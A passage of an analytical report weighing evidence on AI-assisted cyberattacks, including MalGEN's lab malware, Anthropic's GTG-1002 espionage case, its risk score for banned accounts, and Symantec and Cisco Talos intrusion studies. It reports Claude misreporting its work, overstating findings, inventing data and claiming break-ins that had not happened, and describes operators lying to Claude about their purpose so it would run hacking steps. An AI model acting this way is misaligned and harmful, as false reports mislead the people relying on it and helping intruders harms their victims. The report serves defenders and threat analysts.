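I think the count is still a good reason not to rely too heavily on Unit 42's 3%. About two thirds of the files in Arctic Wolf's monthly figures date from July 2025 or later, after Unit 42's records from customers' computers had ended.

### Malware made for a laboratory test

Saha and Shukla (2025), in *MalGEN*, had AI models produce malware to test detection systems. They made 1,920 attempts with eight small open-weight models in an isolated laboratory, which yielded 977 programs that could run. On average, fewer than 5% of the products on VirusTotal flagged a given program, and 45.7% of the programs evaded every product.

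Two differences may explain why this result seems to contradict Unit 42's, in which Palo Alto's products caught every sample. The 977 programs were new, whereas Unit 42's samples were already known to security researchers. VirusTotal relies mainly on what a file looks like, while Palo Alto's products also monitor what a program does.

Saha and Shukla tested how much the second difference matters. They trained seven fairly simple detection systems on the recorded behaviour of older programs, then applied them to the new malware. The systems caught between 63% and 76% of it, compared with 84% to 93% of malware from the older collection. Saha and Shukla don't report how many of the new programs caught this way had been missed by every product on VirusTotal.

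The study doesn't show how many of the 977 programs would have succeeded in an attack. Saha and Shukla checked that the programs ran and recorded what they did, but didn't score whether each one achieved its whole objective. The study also involved no victims, and nobody had to get the programs onto a protected computer. The models were small by 2025 standards, so stronger ones might well give different results.

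### How one file could produce all these results

Suppose a beginner asks a chatbot for a password stealer and leaves the emoji in its comments. If somebody uploads the file to VirusTotal the same day, perhaps no product will flag it, as with nearly half of the MalGEN programs, but that may change. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* looked at files that every product missed on the first scan and at least four flagged later, and found a median delay of seven days. By the next month, after a security company has written about the program, half the products might flag it, as they did with some of Google's families.

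Arctic Wolf's method would count the file on either date because of the emoji. Unit 42's method would include it only if somebody had linked it to AI, and would find it only if an exact copy had reached one of Palo Alto's customers. The beginner may have used the file to steal a neighbour's passwords from a computer with no security software, or may never have sent it to anyone. Each method could give the same count in both cases, so someone would have to investigate the neighbour's computer to find out which happened.

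## The 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude

A malware sample rarely comes with a record of its effects on victims. But when an attacker uses an AI model to run the attack as well as write the code, the model's provider may have part of that record, because the results of each step go back to the model. The best-known example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002.

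According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic estimates that Claude, through the company's programming agent Claude Code, did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, from looking for weaknesses to sorting stolen data. Anthropic says it confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions".

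Anthropic writes that Claude often overstated its findings to the operators and sometimes made up data. It reported obtaining login details that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

This account claims that the group intended to spy, that Claude carried out many steps by itself, and that the group broke into some of its targets. Coverage often merged these three claims. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by reporting that the group used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, which counts every target as breached. The entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists data theft among the operations Claude performed "at approximately 30 entities". Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* also changes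 the targets' location, describing about 30 US targets, whereas Anthropic had called them global.

### The evidence that the group meant to spy

A provider's logs are good evidence of intent. According to Anthropic, the operators named their targets, lied to Claude about the purpose of the work, and had it sort stolen data by intelligence value. This behavior is hard to explain as anything but espionage, although Anthropic has published only a description of the logs.

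Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, testified about the campaign to Congress on 17 December 2025. As evidence about who the operators worked for, he cited the network they used to hide their activity, their choice of targets, and their working hours, which followed the Chinese workday down to the lunch breaks (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that there was other evidence he couldn't disclose.

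The working hours would fit almost anyone with an office job in China, so the case depends heavily on the network evidence, which outsiders can't examine. China's foreign ministry rejected the accusation and said Anthropic had no evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they could have built something private. She suggested to CyberScoop that they wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. Graham gave a simpler reason in written testimony, that Claude was good at coding and at working independently. If Saade is right, publicity was part of the goal, so the number of break-ins is a poor measure of the attack's success.

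### How much Claude did by itself

Anthropic bases its figure of 80 to 90% on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic's shorter post of the same title first gave the speed as thousands of requests per second, and Anthropic corrected it the next day.)

That pace rules out a person typing each request, but it doesn't show that Claude was making the decisions. An ordinary script can work that fast, and the group had built a program around Claude that handed out tasks and tracked the attack. The full logs could show which decisions came from Claude.

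It is also unclear what total the percentage is based on. The full report refers to tactical work, the shorter post to the whole campaign, and Graham's written testimony to the campaign's tasks. In one of the full report's two worked examples, Claude works for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude works for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. If we pair the low figures and pair the high figures, people account for about 3 to 5% of the time, well below the 10 to 20% of effort that Anthropic assigns to them overall.

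None of these figures seems to include building the program that ran the attack. Klein told CyberScoop that this was the hardest part and that people did it. He described the operation as "not fully automatic or fully agentic", meaning that Claude did not run it alone. According to the shorter post, a person had to make a decision at perhaps four to six points in each campaign. So the 80 to 90% is best read as Claude's share of the work once people had built the system and chosen a target.

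Some researchers doubted even that. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, asking why attackers could get such good work out of AI models when everyone else got flattery, refusals and hallucinations. He also wanted to see logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*.

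Anthropic's account partly answers Tentler, because Claude hallucinated for the attackers too. Klein said in The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) that Claude might, for example, report that it had got into an internal system when it hadn't. A model that makes such mistakes can still do most of the work if somebody checks its output. GTG-1002 is also no longer the only case. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes another espionage group, linked to Russia, that sped up its operations by automating them with AI. But that report also comes from Anthropic, so it isn't the independent check Tentler wanted.

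Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, wrote that nobody outside knew which tasks AI had really accelerated and which "could have been done with standard tooling". Anthropic has only partly answered this question about uplift. Klein thought the work would have taken a team of about ten people, and Graham gave Congress a similar figure, which he called preliminary. Neither explained how the company arrived at the estimate. It also compares Claude with human labour, whereas Easterly was asking about the automated tools hackers already had.

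### What Anthropic's logs could show about the break-ins

Because GTG-1002 had Claude operate the hacking tools, Anthropic could see more of the outcome than a provider usually can. Anthropic noticed that Claude was reading far more data than it wrote, and concluded that Claude was analysing stolen material. Anthropic says that at one technology company, Claude searched databases and extracted data for the attackers.

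The Wall Street Journal reported that "as many as four" intrusions succeeded and that some of them yielded sensitive information. Anthropic told the newspaper that the group had not broken into the US government, but wouldn't say whether the group had targeted it. Graham later testified under oath that most of the attempts had failed and a small number had succeeded.

If Claude sometimes claimed to have broken into systems when it hadn't, its own reports of success in logs like these are weak evidence. An investigator has to look at what the target's computers sent back, or ask the target. Anthropic says it validated the intrusions and notified affected organisations, but it hasn't explained how it validated them or said whether any victim confirmed one. It also hasn't named the organisations. The public evidence for the break-ins is therefore Anthropic's own statements, some made under oath.

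The count could also be too low. Anthropic sees only what happens through Claude, and it found signs that the group had passed its access to victims' networks to other teams for longer-term use. Banning the accounts stopped the group from using Claude through them, but wouldn't by itself have removed anyone from those networks.

Anthropic hasn't published how many attempts on the other targets failed and how many it interrupted. There were around 26 other targets if four break-ins succeeded. Some attempts clearly failed. Others may have been unfinished when Anthropic stepped in, since it detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack and banned accounts over the following ten days. Four break-ins out of 30 targets would mean the group had broken into about 13% by the time it lost its accounts. That share could have been higher without the bans.

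### Evidence that outsiders couldn't check

Unlike most reports on hacking campaigns, Anthropic's included no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the addresses of the attackers' computers or the tools they left behind. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explains that other organisations can search their own systems for these traces to find out whether the same group attacked them.

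Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said the report contained nothing defenders could act on. In BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), he suggested that Anthropic left out the indicators to avoid criticism over how little they would show. BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer.

Klein replied through CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to release them publicly. Graham told Congress that the recipients included other leading AI companies. These statements make it more likely that Anthropic had indicators to share, and sharing them may have helped the recipients. But a company that didn't receive the indicators can't use them to check whether it was a target,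 and the public accounts don't include any recipient's findings.

Publishing the indicators would have let a victim confirm a break-in, but an indicator such as the address of an attacker's computer doesn't show whether a person or a model chose the next step. Someone independent would have to read the logs to find that out, which is what Tentler asked for. Anthropic could have let an outside investigator read them without publishing anything sensitive.

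### Familiar tools

Beaumont's other objection was that the attackers "aren't inventing something new". He pointed out that they used off-the-shelf tools that security products can already detect, and thought the effect on defenders' work should be close to zero.

Anthropic agrees that the attackers used common tools. Its report describes an operation that relied overwhelmingly on open-source software, and Graham testified that the campaign produced no fundamentally new techniques. But Anthropic argues that if a group can do this with common tools and a model to coordinate them, less skilled groups may soon manage it too. Ars Technica disagrees, comparing AI with decades-old hacking toolkits such as Metasploit, which it says were useful but did not make attacks much more severe.

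The objection is strong against any claim that Claude gave the group a new kind of weapon, but it is less reassuring about the attacks themselves. If Anthropic is right about the handful of break-ins, the existing defences at those organisations didn't stop them. Detection may well explain why many of the other attempts failed, though nobody has published the data needed to confirm this.

### How Anthropic described the outcome in June 2026

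Anthropic returned to the case seven months later in a study of accounts it had banned. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) gave GTG-1002 the highest possible risk score, 100, and wrote that it had "successfully compromised government and critical infrastructure targets across multiple countries".

The June sentence sounds more serious than "a handful of successful intrusions", but the November report had already named government agencies and major technology companies among the organisations that Claude got into. The June sentence adds critical infrastructure, which the November report didn't mention. It also says the organisations the group broke into were "across multiple countries", a phrase the November report used only for the targets.

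The June wording could describe the same few break-ins rather than newly found victims, because the US government counts chemicals, financial services and information technology as critical infrastructure. Guru and colleagues give no new number and don't say they have revised the old one. They also leave out the 30 targets, so someone who reads only the June account can't tell that most of the attempts failed. Both accounts describe the theft of information and neither reports sabotage, although "critical infrastructure" may make readers think of power cuts.

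Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter post from the same day, describes the group only as "attempting to infiltrate targets around the world". Anthropic therefore described the same campaign as a set of attempts in one post and a set of successes in the other. Both descriptions are accurate if some attempts succeeded, but they would give very different impressions if a threat analyst quoted only one.

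### Why a low success rate doesn't settle the danger

Ars Technica asks what use the automation is if so few attacks succeed, and whether the group would have done better with more human involvement. Murray suggests that Claude's false reports may explain the low success rate. That is plausible, but good defences and Anthropic's bans are also plausible explanations. We also can't say whether a 13% success rate is low for this kind of target, because neither Ars Technica nor Anthropic gives a figure for similar campaigns run by people.

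Even if human hackers would have had a higher success rate, using Claude could still have produced more victims by letting the attackers try more targets. Suppose ten people working by hand can attack ten organisations in a month and break into four. If Claude lets each of them do the work of ten, as Anthropic estimates, they can attack 100 organisations in the same month. At a 13% success rate they would break into 13, more than three times as many as before, even though the rate is two thirds lower. On these assumptions, using Claude would reduce the number of victims only if the success rate fell below 4%.

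A spy may also need only one success. If each attempt has a 2% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one break-in is 45% after 30 attempts and 95% after 150. These figures are probably too high, because a defence that stops a tool at one organisation will often stop it at the next, so real attempts aren't fully independent. At the same hearing, Royal Hansen of Google reminded Congress of the old saying that an attacker has to be right once and a defender every time, though he was arguing that AI could help defenders manage it.

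A success rate also counts every target equally, though the files of one foreign ministry could be worth more to an intelligence service than those of the other 29 organisations combined. Outsiders can't judge how much this campaign was worth to the group because Anthropic hasn't disclosed enough about the stolen data.

Failed attempts still carry risks for the attacker. A clumsy break-in can alert the target, and Anthropic reports that the sustained activity eventually triggered its detection systems, so trying many targets at once may have helped expose the group. The group lost its accounts within weeks, which couldn't have happened if it had been running an open-weight model on its own computers.

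## A risk score for 832 banned accounts

Anthropic had some evidence of what GTG-1002 achieved. It has much less for most banned accounts, but it still has to decide which ones deserve attention first. Guru and colleagues rank accounts by an AI Risk Enablement Score, on which GTG-1002 received the maximum. Their June 2026 study applies the score to 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

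The score measures how worrying a case is on a scale from 0 to 100. It is not the percentage chance that an attack would have worked. The main finding is that the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

### How Anthropic chose the accounts

Automated systems and human investigators found the accounts. Guru and colleagues kept only those with enough detail to match the activity to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' methods. They don't say how many they left out.

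The team summarized what the person behind each account did, then identified the techniques in each summary. The resulting 13,873 actions covered 482 techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's tactics, such as getting into a network or stealing data.

An "action" here seems closer to a type of request than to a step in an attack. Accounts averaged about 17 actions, and the median account used 16 different techniques, so the team probably counted each technique about once per account. If so, someone who asked for help with malware once would look much the same as someone who asked every day for a month.

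A matched technique also doesn't show that anyone used it on a victim. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the telecoms company's yearly report on data breaches, analyses 793 of the accounts from an earlier version of the data. Verizon says the matches include both people who had Claude write code for a technique and people who had Claude carry it out.

### What goes into the score

The score is the sum of three parts:

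- **Threat (up to 35 points)** covers how clear the person's intent is, how skilled they are, what threat intelligence shows about them, and how they try to avoid detection.
- **Vulnerability (up to 35 points)** covers how much the model could help with the requested harm and how the person reached it. Claude Code and direct programming access score highest because they make it easier to automate an attack.
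- **Impact (up to 30 points)** covers real or potential consequences, as judged by Anthropic's automated classifiers and its investigators.

The second part's name, "vulnerability", is confusing because the word usually refers to the target in risk assessment. RAND, an American research institute, defines it in its work on terrorism risk as the probability that an attack causes damage once launched. Anthropic uses it to mean the model's ability to help. No part of Anthropic's score directly measures the target's defences, though they often determine whether an attack succeeds.

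Claude grades the person's technical skill, based on their prompts and use of tools. Skill is hard to judge from a conversation in which the model does much of the work. If a beginner asks for a program and Claude writes a sophisticated one, the record contains code that the beginner may not understand. An expert who types short, careless prompts could look like a beginner.

Guru and colleagues checked how much the skill grade matters by removing it from the score. The six highest accounts stayed in the same order, and the rankings of all 832 accounts with and without the grade had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. So errors in Claude's grading probably don't change the ranking much. The check doesn't show whether the grades or the other parts of the score are right.

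### Adding and multiplying

Traditional risk formulas multiply their factors together. RAND's formula is the probability of an attack times the probability that it causes damage times the expected size of the damage. If any of the three is zero, so is the risk, which makes sense because an attack that can't happen or can't work does no harm.

Anthropic adds the parts rather than multiplying them so that the score stays useful when one part is missing or unclear. Guru and colleagues give the example of an attacker who builds working malware with Claude but has no known victim. Multiplying would make this attacker's overall score zero because the impact score is zero, although Anthropic would want to catch the case early.

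One hypothetical account belongs to a moderately skilled thief who used Claude to steal a shop's customer list. Another belongs to an expert who told Claude he wanted to extort money from hospitals and got working ransomware from it, but hasn't used it on anyone.

| | Thief with a victim | Expert without a victim |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 20 | 30 |
| Vulnerability | 20 | 30 |
| Impact | 20 | 0 |
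| Parts added | 60 | 60 |
| Parts multiplied | 8,000 | 0 |

Addition ranks the two accounts equally. Multiplication puts the expert at the bottom of the list, level with someone who has done nothing at all. (The 8,000 has no meaning except as a way to rank accounts.)

The difference comes entirely from the expert's zero for impact, which he arguably shouldn't get. Anthropic's impact part allows points for potential consequences, and ransomware meant for hospitals has many. If an investigator gave the expert 10 points for impact, he would rank above the thief whether the parts were added (70 to 60) or multiplied (9,000 to 8,000). RAND's formula wouldn't produce a zero here, because it uses the chance of a future attack and the damage expected from it. Multiplication fails in Anthropic's example because a zero for harm that nobody has seen yet makes the whole score zero, as if the harm were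 impossible.

Addition avoids this mistake, but it also gives points when the risk is zero. Suppose the expert's ransomware could never run on any hospital's computers. Multiplying by a zero chance of success would correctly give a score of zero, while adding would still give him points for intent and skill.

The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) concludes that multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence is not an adequate way to calculate terrorism risk, because the factors aren't independent. For example, attackers can respond to a strong defence by choosing another target, so a change in vulnerability also changes the threat. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argues that such formulas can lead governments to spend money on the wrong defences. A sum of points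 still isn't an estimate of risk, and Anthropic doesn't present it as one. Guru and colleagues write that the scores are "not predictions of whether an attack will be successful".

### The rise from 33% to 56%

The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% to 56.1%. Guru and colleagues think this suggests that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily.

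Nearly all of the rise was from low to medium. Anthropic also has high and critical categories, but Verizon reports that fewer than 1% of its 793 accounts were in either. The finding is therefore weak evidence about whether the most dangerous attackers became more common.

The banned accounts that Anthropic could describe in detail scored higher in the second half of the year, and the change is too large to plausibly be chance in a group of this size. But several things could have raised their scores without attackers becoming more dangerous.

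Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise in the share of banned accounts at medium risk or above. Suppose 1,200 attackers use Claude in each half of the year, and 400 of them are at medium risk or above. In the first half, Anthropic catches a quarter of each group, or 100 of the 400 and 200 of the 800 low-risk attackers. So 33% of the banned accounts are at medium risk or above. In the second half, it catches 250 of the 400 and still 200 of the 800. The share rises to 56%, though the attackers are the same. Detection of the more serious cases would have to improve by a factor of 2.5 to explain the whole rise this way, which is a lot, but a smaller improvement could explain part of it.

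Better detection could also raise an individual account's score. The impact part of the score uses the output of Anthropic's classifiers, and Verizon lists the number of detection hits among the signals behind the ratings. If Anthropic added classifiers during the year, the same behaviour could have set off more of them in February 2026 than in April 2025.

Including only well-documented accounts matters too, because a long operation gives investigators more to describe than a short conversation does. If more people began using Claude for long tasks, or if investigators began writing fuller summaries of serious cases, more of those cases would have had enough detail to be included.

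Changes in the model or its users could also raise scores. Points for vulnerability depend on how much the model can help, so a stronger Claude could raise the score of someone who made the same requests as before. That would be a real reason for concern, even though the attacker hadn't changed. Skilled attackers might have switched to Claude from another company's model, which would raise Anthropic's figures without increasing the number of attacks worldwide.

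A move towards Claude Code seems a less likely explanation. Using it adds points to the risk score, and 80% of the accounts used it, but Guru and colleagues found no statistically detectable difference in risk between people who used it and people who used only the chat window or direct programming access.

The strongest evidence for Anthropic's reading is a shift in what people asked for. Requests related to finding accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and those related to automated data theft by 6.2%, while requests related to building attack tools fell by 12% and those related to phishing (tricking people with fake messages) by 8.6%. This fits the idea that attackers were using Claude at later stages, but the changes are small compared with the jump in scores. Guru and colleagues also report that the most common techniques barely changed and that the median account used 16 techniques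 in both halves. The shift in techniques seems unlikely to explain most of the rise in scores.

Anthropic could narrow this down by rescoring the first half's accounts with the second half's classifiers and investigators' standards. It could also publish the change in each of the three parts. A rise mainly in threat would point towards the attackers, and a rise mainly in vulnerability would point towards the model.

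### Accounts that moved through a network

Most accounts in the study used Claude to prepare for attacks. Anthropic reports that 560 of the 832 accounts (67.3%) used it to write malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means going from one computer to others inside a network after breaking in.

Those 54 accounts had a mean score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832. Guru and colleagues report that no other technique predicted a high score nearly as well. They conclude that a switch from preparing an attack to working inside a live network is a key sign that AI is giving an attacker a lot of help.

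An investigator has good reason to look for this, because someone who needs help moving through a company's network may already be inside it. But the match with MITRE ATT&CK doesn't prove that they are. Under Verizon's description, a person who asked Claude to write a tool for lateral movement could also count, even if they never broke into anything.

The higher scores may also partly result from how the score is calculated. Guru and colleagues describe lateral movement as one of the activities with the highest "risk weight in our scoring". If that means the score gives extra points for it, accounts that do it will score higher whether or not they are more dangerous. To test the finding properly, Anthropic would need a measure of harm independent of the score, such as confirmed break-ins.

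### Why skill and variety predict so little

Investigators have traditionally judged attackers by their skill and by how many techniques they use. In this study, skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score, and the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score. Squaring these figures shows that each accounts for only 7 or 8% of the variation.

Anthropic reports that the least skilled people used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. GTG-1002 used 30, but some accounts that Anthropic rated low risk used more.

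Guru and colleagues argue that these signals no longer work well because AI can do the technical work for a beginner. That is plausible, but the figures would also be low if Claude is bad at grading skill, because random errors in a measurement weaken its correlation with everything else. The way accounts entered the study could also lower the figures. If Anthropic tends to notice unskilled people only when they do something alarming, but notices skilled people even for minor activity, the unskilled people in the study would look unusually dangerous, and skill would seem to matter less than it does among attackers in general.

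To show that skill has become a worse guide, Anthropic would also need the same correlation from before attackers had AI, and there is no such figure.

### Using the score

The best argument for the score is that a provider can act on it before anyone gets hurt. If Anthropic ranked accounts only by the harm it had seen, the expert with the hospital ransomware would rank last until he attacked a hospital. Guru and colleagues also want to catch cases with no bad intent, such as an inexperienced user who accidentally produces a self-spreading attack program while experimenting with a coding tool. Banning that user may achieve little, but Anthropic needs to know that its model will write such a program, because the next person to ask may want to use it.

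Anthropic has already used the results to expand its detection of techniques associated with high scores. This is a good use of a ranking, but it will make next year's scores harder to compare with this year's, because the new detection tools may push scores up.

A score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% chance of harm, nor does an 80 mean an account is twice as dangerous as one with a 40. An account can reach 70 points with no impact. To turn scores into probabilities, Anthropic would have to follow many accounts with similar scores and count how many went on to hurt someone, which is hard to do once it has banned them.

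The score doesn't measure uplift either, although Guru and colleagues sometimes write as if it did. It doesn't compare what someone did with Claude to what they could have done without it. Verizon offers some evidence on this point. It counted the known malicious programs and hacking tools that already used each technique in its share of the data. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. So most people were asking for help with things that existing tools could do. Claude may still have saved them time, or helped people who couldn't have used those tools.

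Verizon also compared the requests with its own records of breaches. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network, but the share of real breaches that began with phishing has barely moved in recent years. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against the organisations in its records. The comparison is rough, because the share can stay steady while the number of breaches grows, and Verizon's data leaves out fraud against individuals.

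## Attacks reconstructed from files and commands left behind

Anthropic scored its banned accounts mainly on what people asked Claude to do, and providers often have no record of what happened next. That evidence may be on the victim's network, where security software logs an intruder's commands, or on the attacker's own server, along with target lists and stolen data. With enough of these traces, investigators can work out the sequence of a whole operation and check what each step achieved. ESET couldn't do that with PromptLock, the research prototype mistaken for criminal ransomware, because it had copies of the program but no attack to investigate.

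### An intrusion that changed overnight

In September 2026, attackers broke into an American retailer. *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer* (2026), by the security company Symantec, reports that they worked by hand on one day and apparently with AI on the next.

On 22 September the attackers were typing commands on the retailer's public web server. Symantec counted 110 separate actions, averaging about 45 characters each, and three typing mistakes, which the attackers corrected within seconds. Security software stopped every malicious program they tried to run. They launched one of the programs five times in about 20 minutes without changing their approach.

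On 23 September the attackers ran around 50 long scripts in roughly two hours. The median script had more than 500 characters, and none contained a typing mistake. At one point they began querying the retailer's network monitoring software, and about 10 minutes later they were running commands on a second server.

The attackers then stole login details for the retailer's network. Symantec thinks they wanted money, partly because they had searched for passwords in files connected to the shop tills. It also thinks they may have been preparing to install ransomware. But it observed no data theft or encryption, so although the intrusion made progress, there is no evidence that the attackers achieved their aim.

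### Whether AI revived the attack

This case comes closer than most real cases to a comparison with and without AI. Both phases involved the same retailer and the same web server, and they were only a night apart. Symantec concludes that AI got a failing attack moving again.

But Symantec also found that similar scripts had appeared on three database servers in the same network on 18 September, four days before the manual phase. So the attackers probably didn't start using AI on the night of the 22nd. The attack as a whole also looks less stuck than the headline suggests, because work had stalled on one web server while somebody could already run scripts on three other machines.

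The order of events (AI, then typing, then AI again) could support Symantec's case. If an attack speeds up whenever AI is in use and slows down whenever it isn't, coincidence is a less likely explanation. But that argument only holds if the same person did similar work each time, which we don't know.

A different person may have taken over. If a clumsy member of the group handed the job to a more skilled one, the mistakes would disappear and the results would improve, with or without AI. Symantec reports that comments disappeared from the attackers' scripts between 19 and 22 September and came back in a different style. It thinks the attackers may have used more than one AI model, but the change could also mean that more than one person worked on the scripts.

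The attackers could also have learned something overnight. By the morning of the 23rd they knew that the security software recognised their programs, and they had had time to read about the retailer's systems. They then went through the monitoring software, a route they don't seem to have tried from the web server before. If that route was easier, someone typing by hand might have got through too. An AI model may have suggested it, which would count as uplift, but a person could have had the same idea.

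Symantec never saw a conversation with an AI model and couldn't identify which model the attackers used. It still has high confidence that AI was involved, based on the style of the scripts and especially on their comments. Some comments stated a hypothesis, referred to earlier results and revised a previous conclusion. They are fairly strong evidence, because a script prepared in advance couldn't refer to results from this intrusion, and people rarely write out their reasoning in a command they will use once.

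Symantec has only moderate confidence about how the attacker used AI. At least seven seconds passed between one script and the next, and pauses of two to eight minutes came before changes of strategy. Symantec takes these gaps to mean that a person was copying results into an AI tool and copying its answers back.

The evidence is weaker for the day without AI. The typing mistakes show that a person was at the keyboard, but that person could have been copying advice from a chatbot open in another window. Symantec may therefore be comparing two ways of using AI.

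The speed of the intrusion is the best support for Symantec's reading. Symantec says that none of the techniques were new, but that the attackers found a complicated way forward more quickly and applied it more reliably. Ten minutes is very little time to make sense of unfamiliar software, and AI models are good at this sort of task. AI probably did speed up the intrusion, but it is much less clear that the attackers would have stayed stuck without it.

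Symantec found that the attack on the retailer shared some files and infrastructure with intrusions at two other organisations in July and August, neither of which showed signs of AI use. How far the attackers got in those intrusions would be better evidence of what they can do without AI than their poor results on one day at the retailer. Symantec has also investigated dozens of AI-assisted attacks since May 2026, so it may be able to compare their pace with that of ordinary intrusions. That comparison would have to allow for AI-assisted attacks that leave no obvious traces.

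### Conversations recovered from attackers

AI programming tools often keep a record of their conversations on the user's computer. In 2026 Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the American technology company Cisco, published a study of such records that it had collected from attackers and other suspicious users. With these records, it didn't have to guess from the style of a script. In several cases Talos also had the programs people built and the results those programs saved, so it could compare what someone asked for with what they got.

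One person wanted to send real messages to tens of millions of old email addresses to find out which still worked. The messages gave their sender as a social website that many recipients had probably never joined. The AI model did nearly all the engineering, often on instructions as short as "u do it".

The system sent mail and recorded deliveries and bounces, but its messages failed authentication, the check email providers use to verify that a message comes from its stated sender. The daily pass rate was 0.0% throughout the recorded period, and Gmail began to limit how much of the mail it accepted. The system's statistics were also unreliable. One report showed 2,050 messages sent and 2,050 delivered, which the operator found hard to believe. Talos says the AI spent a substantial share of the sessions repairing problems that its own earlier changes had caused.

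The records also contain messages for a later campaign to advertise a mobile game. Talos confirms that the AI drafted them but found no evidence confirming that anyone sent them. Someone with only the conversations, which are often all a provider has, might have described a huge and sophisticated mailing operation.

Another operator, probably a French speaker, used AI to build tools that searched the internet for vulnerable websites and copied passwords and other secrets from them. Talos recovered the tools, their output and the operator's standing instructions to the AI, but no conversation. One target list contained 9,180 computers, and the names of the output files suggest that the operator collected material from 54 targets.

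That would be a success rate of 0.6% if all 54 came from that list, but they may not have, because the operator's notes mention other lists with millions of entries. Talos also found that the tools had exaggerated features, some of which didn't work as advertised. The 54 sets of stolen material are therefore much better evidence of danger than any description of the tools' features.

In a third operation, a Turkish-speaking attacker mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers. It was one of the clearest successes in the study, with 582 connected machines at its peak and payment records showing that it earned money. The attacker's servers were full of AI tools, but the recovered conversations don't connect them to building or running the mining software. The attacker may have used AI for that too, in conversations that Talos doesn't have, or may have written the software without it.

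So the evidence about AI's role is strongest for the mailing system, which worked badly, and weakest for the mining, which worked well. Listing both as "AI-enabled attacks" would hide this difference.

A tool can also work as designed and achieve nothing. A Brazilian operator had an AI model build and run a password-guessing program, whose log recorded around 1.9 million guesses and no successful logins. The operator's intent is also unclear, because only some of the work looked like legitimate security testing.

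### How much the person's skill matters

Talos concludes that the user's skill largely determines how much they can achieve with AI. One novice wanted to flood websites with traffic from nearly 2,000 Android televisions that he seemed to control. The AI model wrote him a basic program, but he didn't understand it and kept having to ask for repairs. Talos contrasts people like him with the makers of Hephaestus, a toolkit that used AI agents to run several campaigns over a number of months and broke into a series of targets, mostly in Southeast Asia.

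The person behind the mailing system falls between them. Talos rates him as intermediate to advanced at running bulk email but only novice to intermediate at programming. AI let him build something he probably couldn't have built alone, and his knowledge of email helped him notice when the AI's reports made no sense.

This can be reconciled with Anthropic's study of banned accounts, in which skill was only weakly related to the rest of the risk score. That score includes intent and potential harm, while Talos looked at what people managed to do. A beginner who asks for something frightening and gets a program that barely works could score high in Anthropic's study and still count as a failure in Talos's analysis.

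Talos's finding is also a judgement based on cases, not a measurement. Its analysts had to assess each person's skill from the same files that showed the results, so a successful operation could easily make the person behind it look like an expert. They had no record of what these people could do before they had AI. If skilled people get better results with AI, that may be because AI helps them more, or because they would have done better anyway.

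### UAT-10147: 650,000 targets and a few dozen break-ins

In August 2026, Cisco Talos reported on UAT-10147, its name for a Chinese-speaking group that attacks web servers. Talos described the group's use of AI as a move "toward semi-autonomous offensive orchestration". In December, *Countering AI with AI* (Chen, 2026) presented Talos's analysis of 6,360 files from one of the group's servers. The files contained 656,857 targets, but Chen writes that evidence of successful break-ins was "more limited".

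The two reports don't conflict, because the August one describes how the group worked and the December one adds what came of it.

*UAT-10147's Exposed Server Shows AI Scales Attacks, Not Success*, ThreatRoundup's summary of the December findings, reports that the group ran commands on 24 of 13,028 servers that used one type of software and on 18 servers that used another. It got past the login on 19 servers of a third type, and the logs contain a second confirmation that it controlled six of them. Many other attacks reached far more systems but had few confirmed successes.

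Those three results add up to 61 servers, if none appears twice. That is about one in 11,000 of the systems on the target list, but this isn't really a success rate, because the list includes systems that the group only scanned. For the first type of software alone, the same files give a rate of one in 540, about 20 times higher.

The group put more effort into a Vietnamese government server:

| Step | What the files show |
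|---|---|
| Download data packages from the server | Succeeded twice, and revealed usernames and the names of computers |
| Use those usernames to guess passwords | Attempted, with no confirmed login |
| Take control through several software flaws | Attempted, with no confirmed result |
| Crack an encryption key | Failed after ten days |

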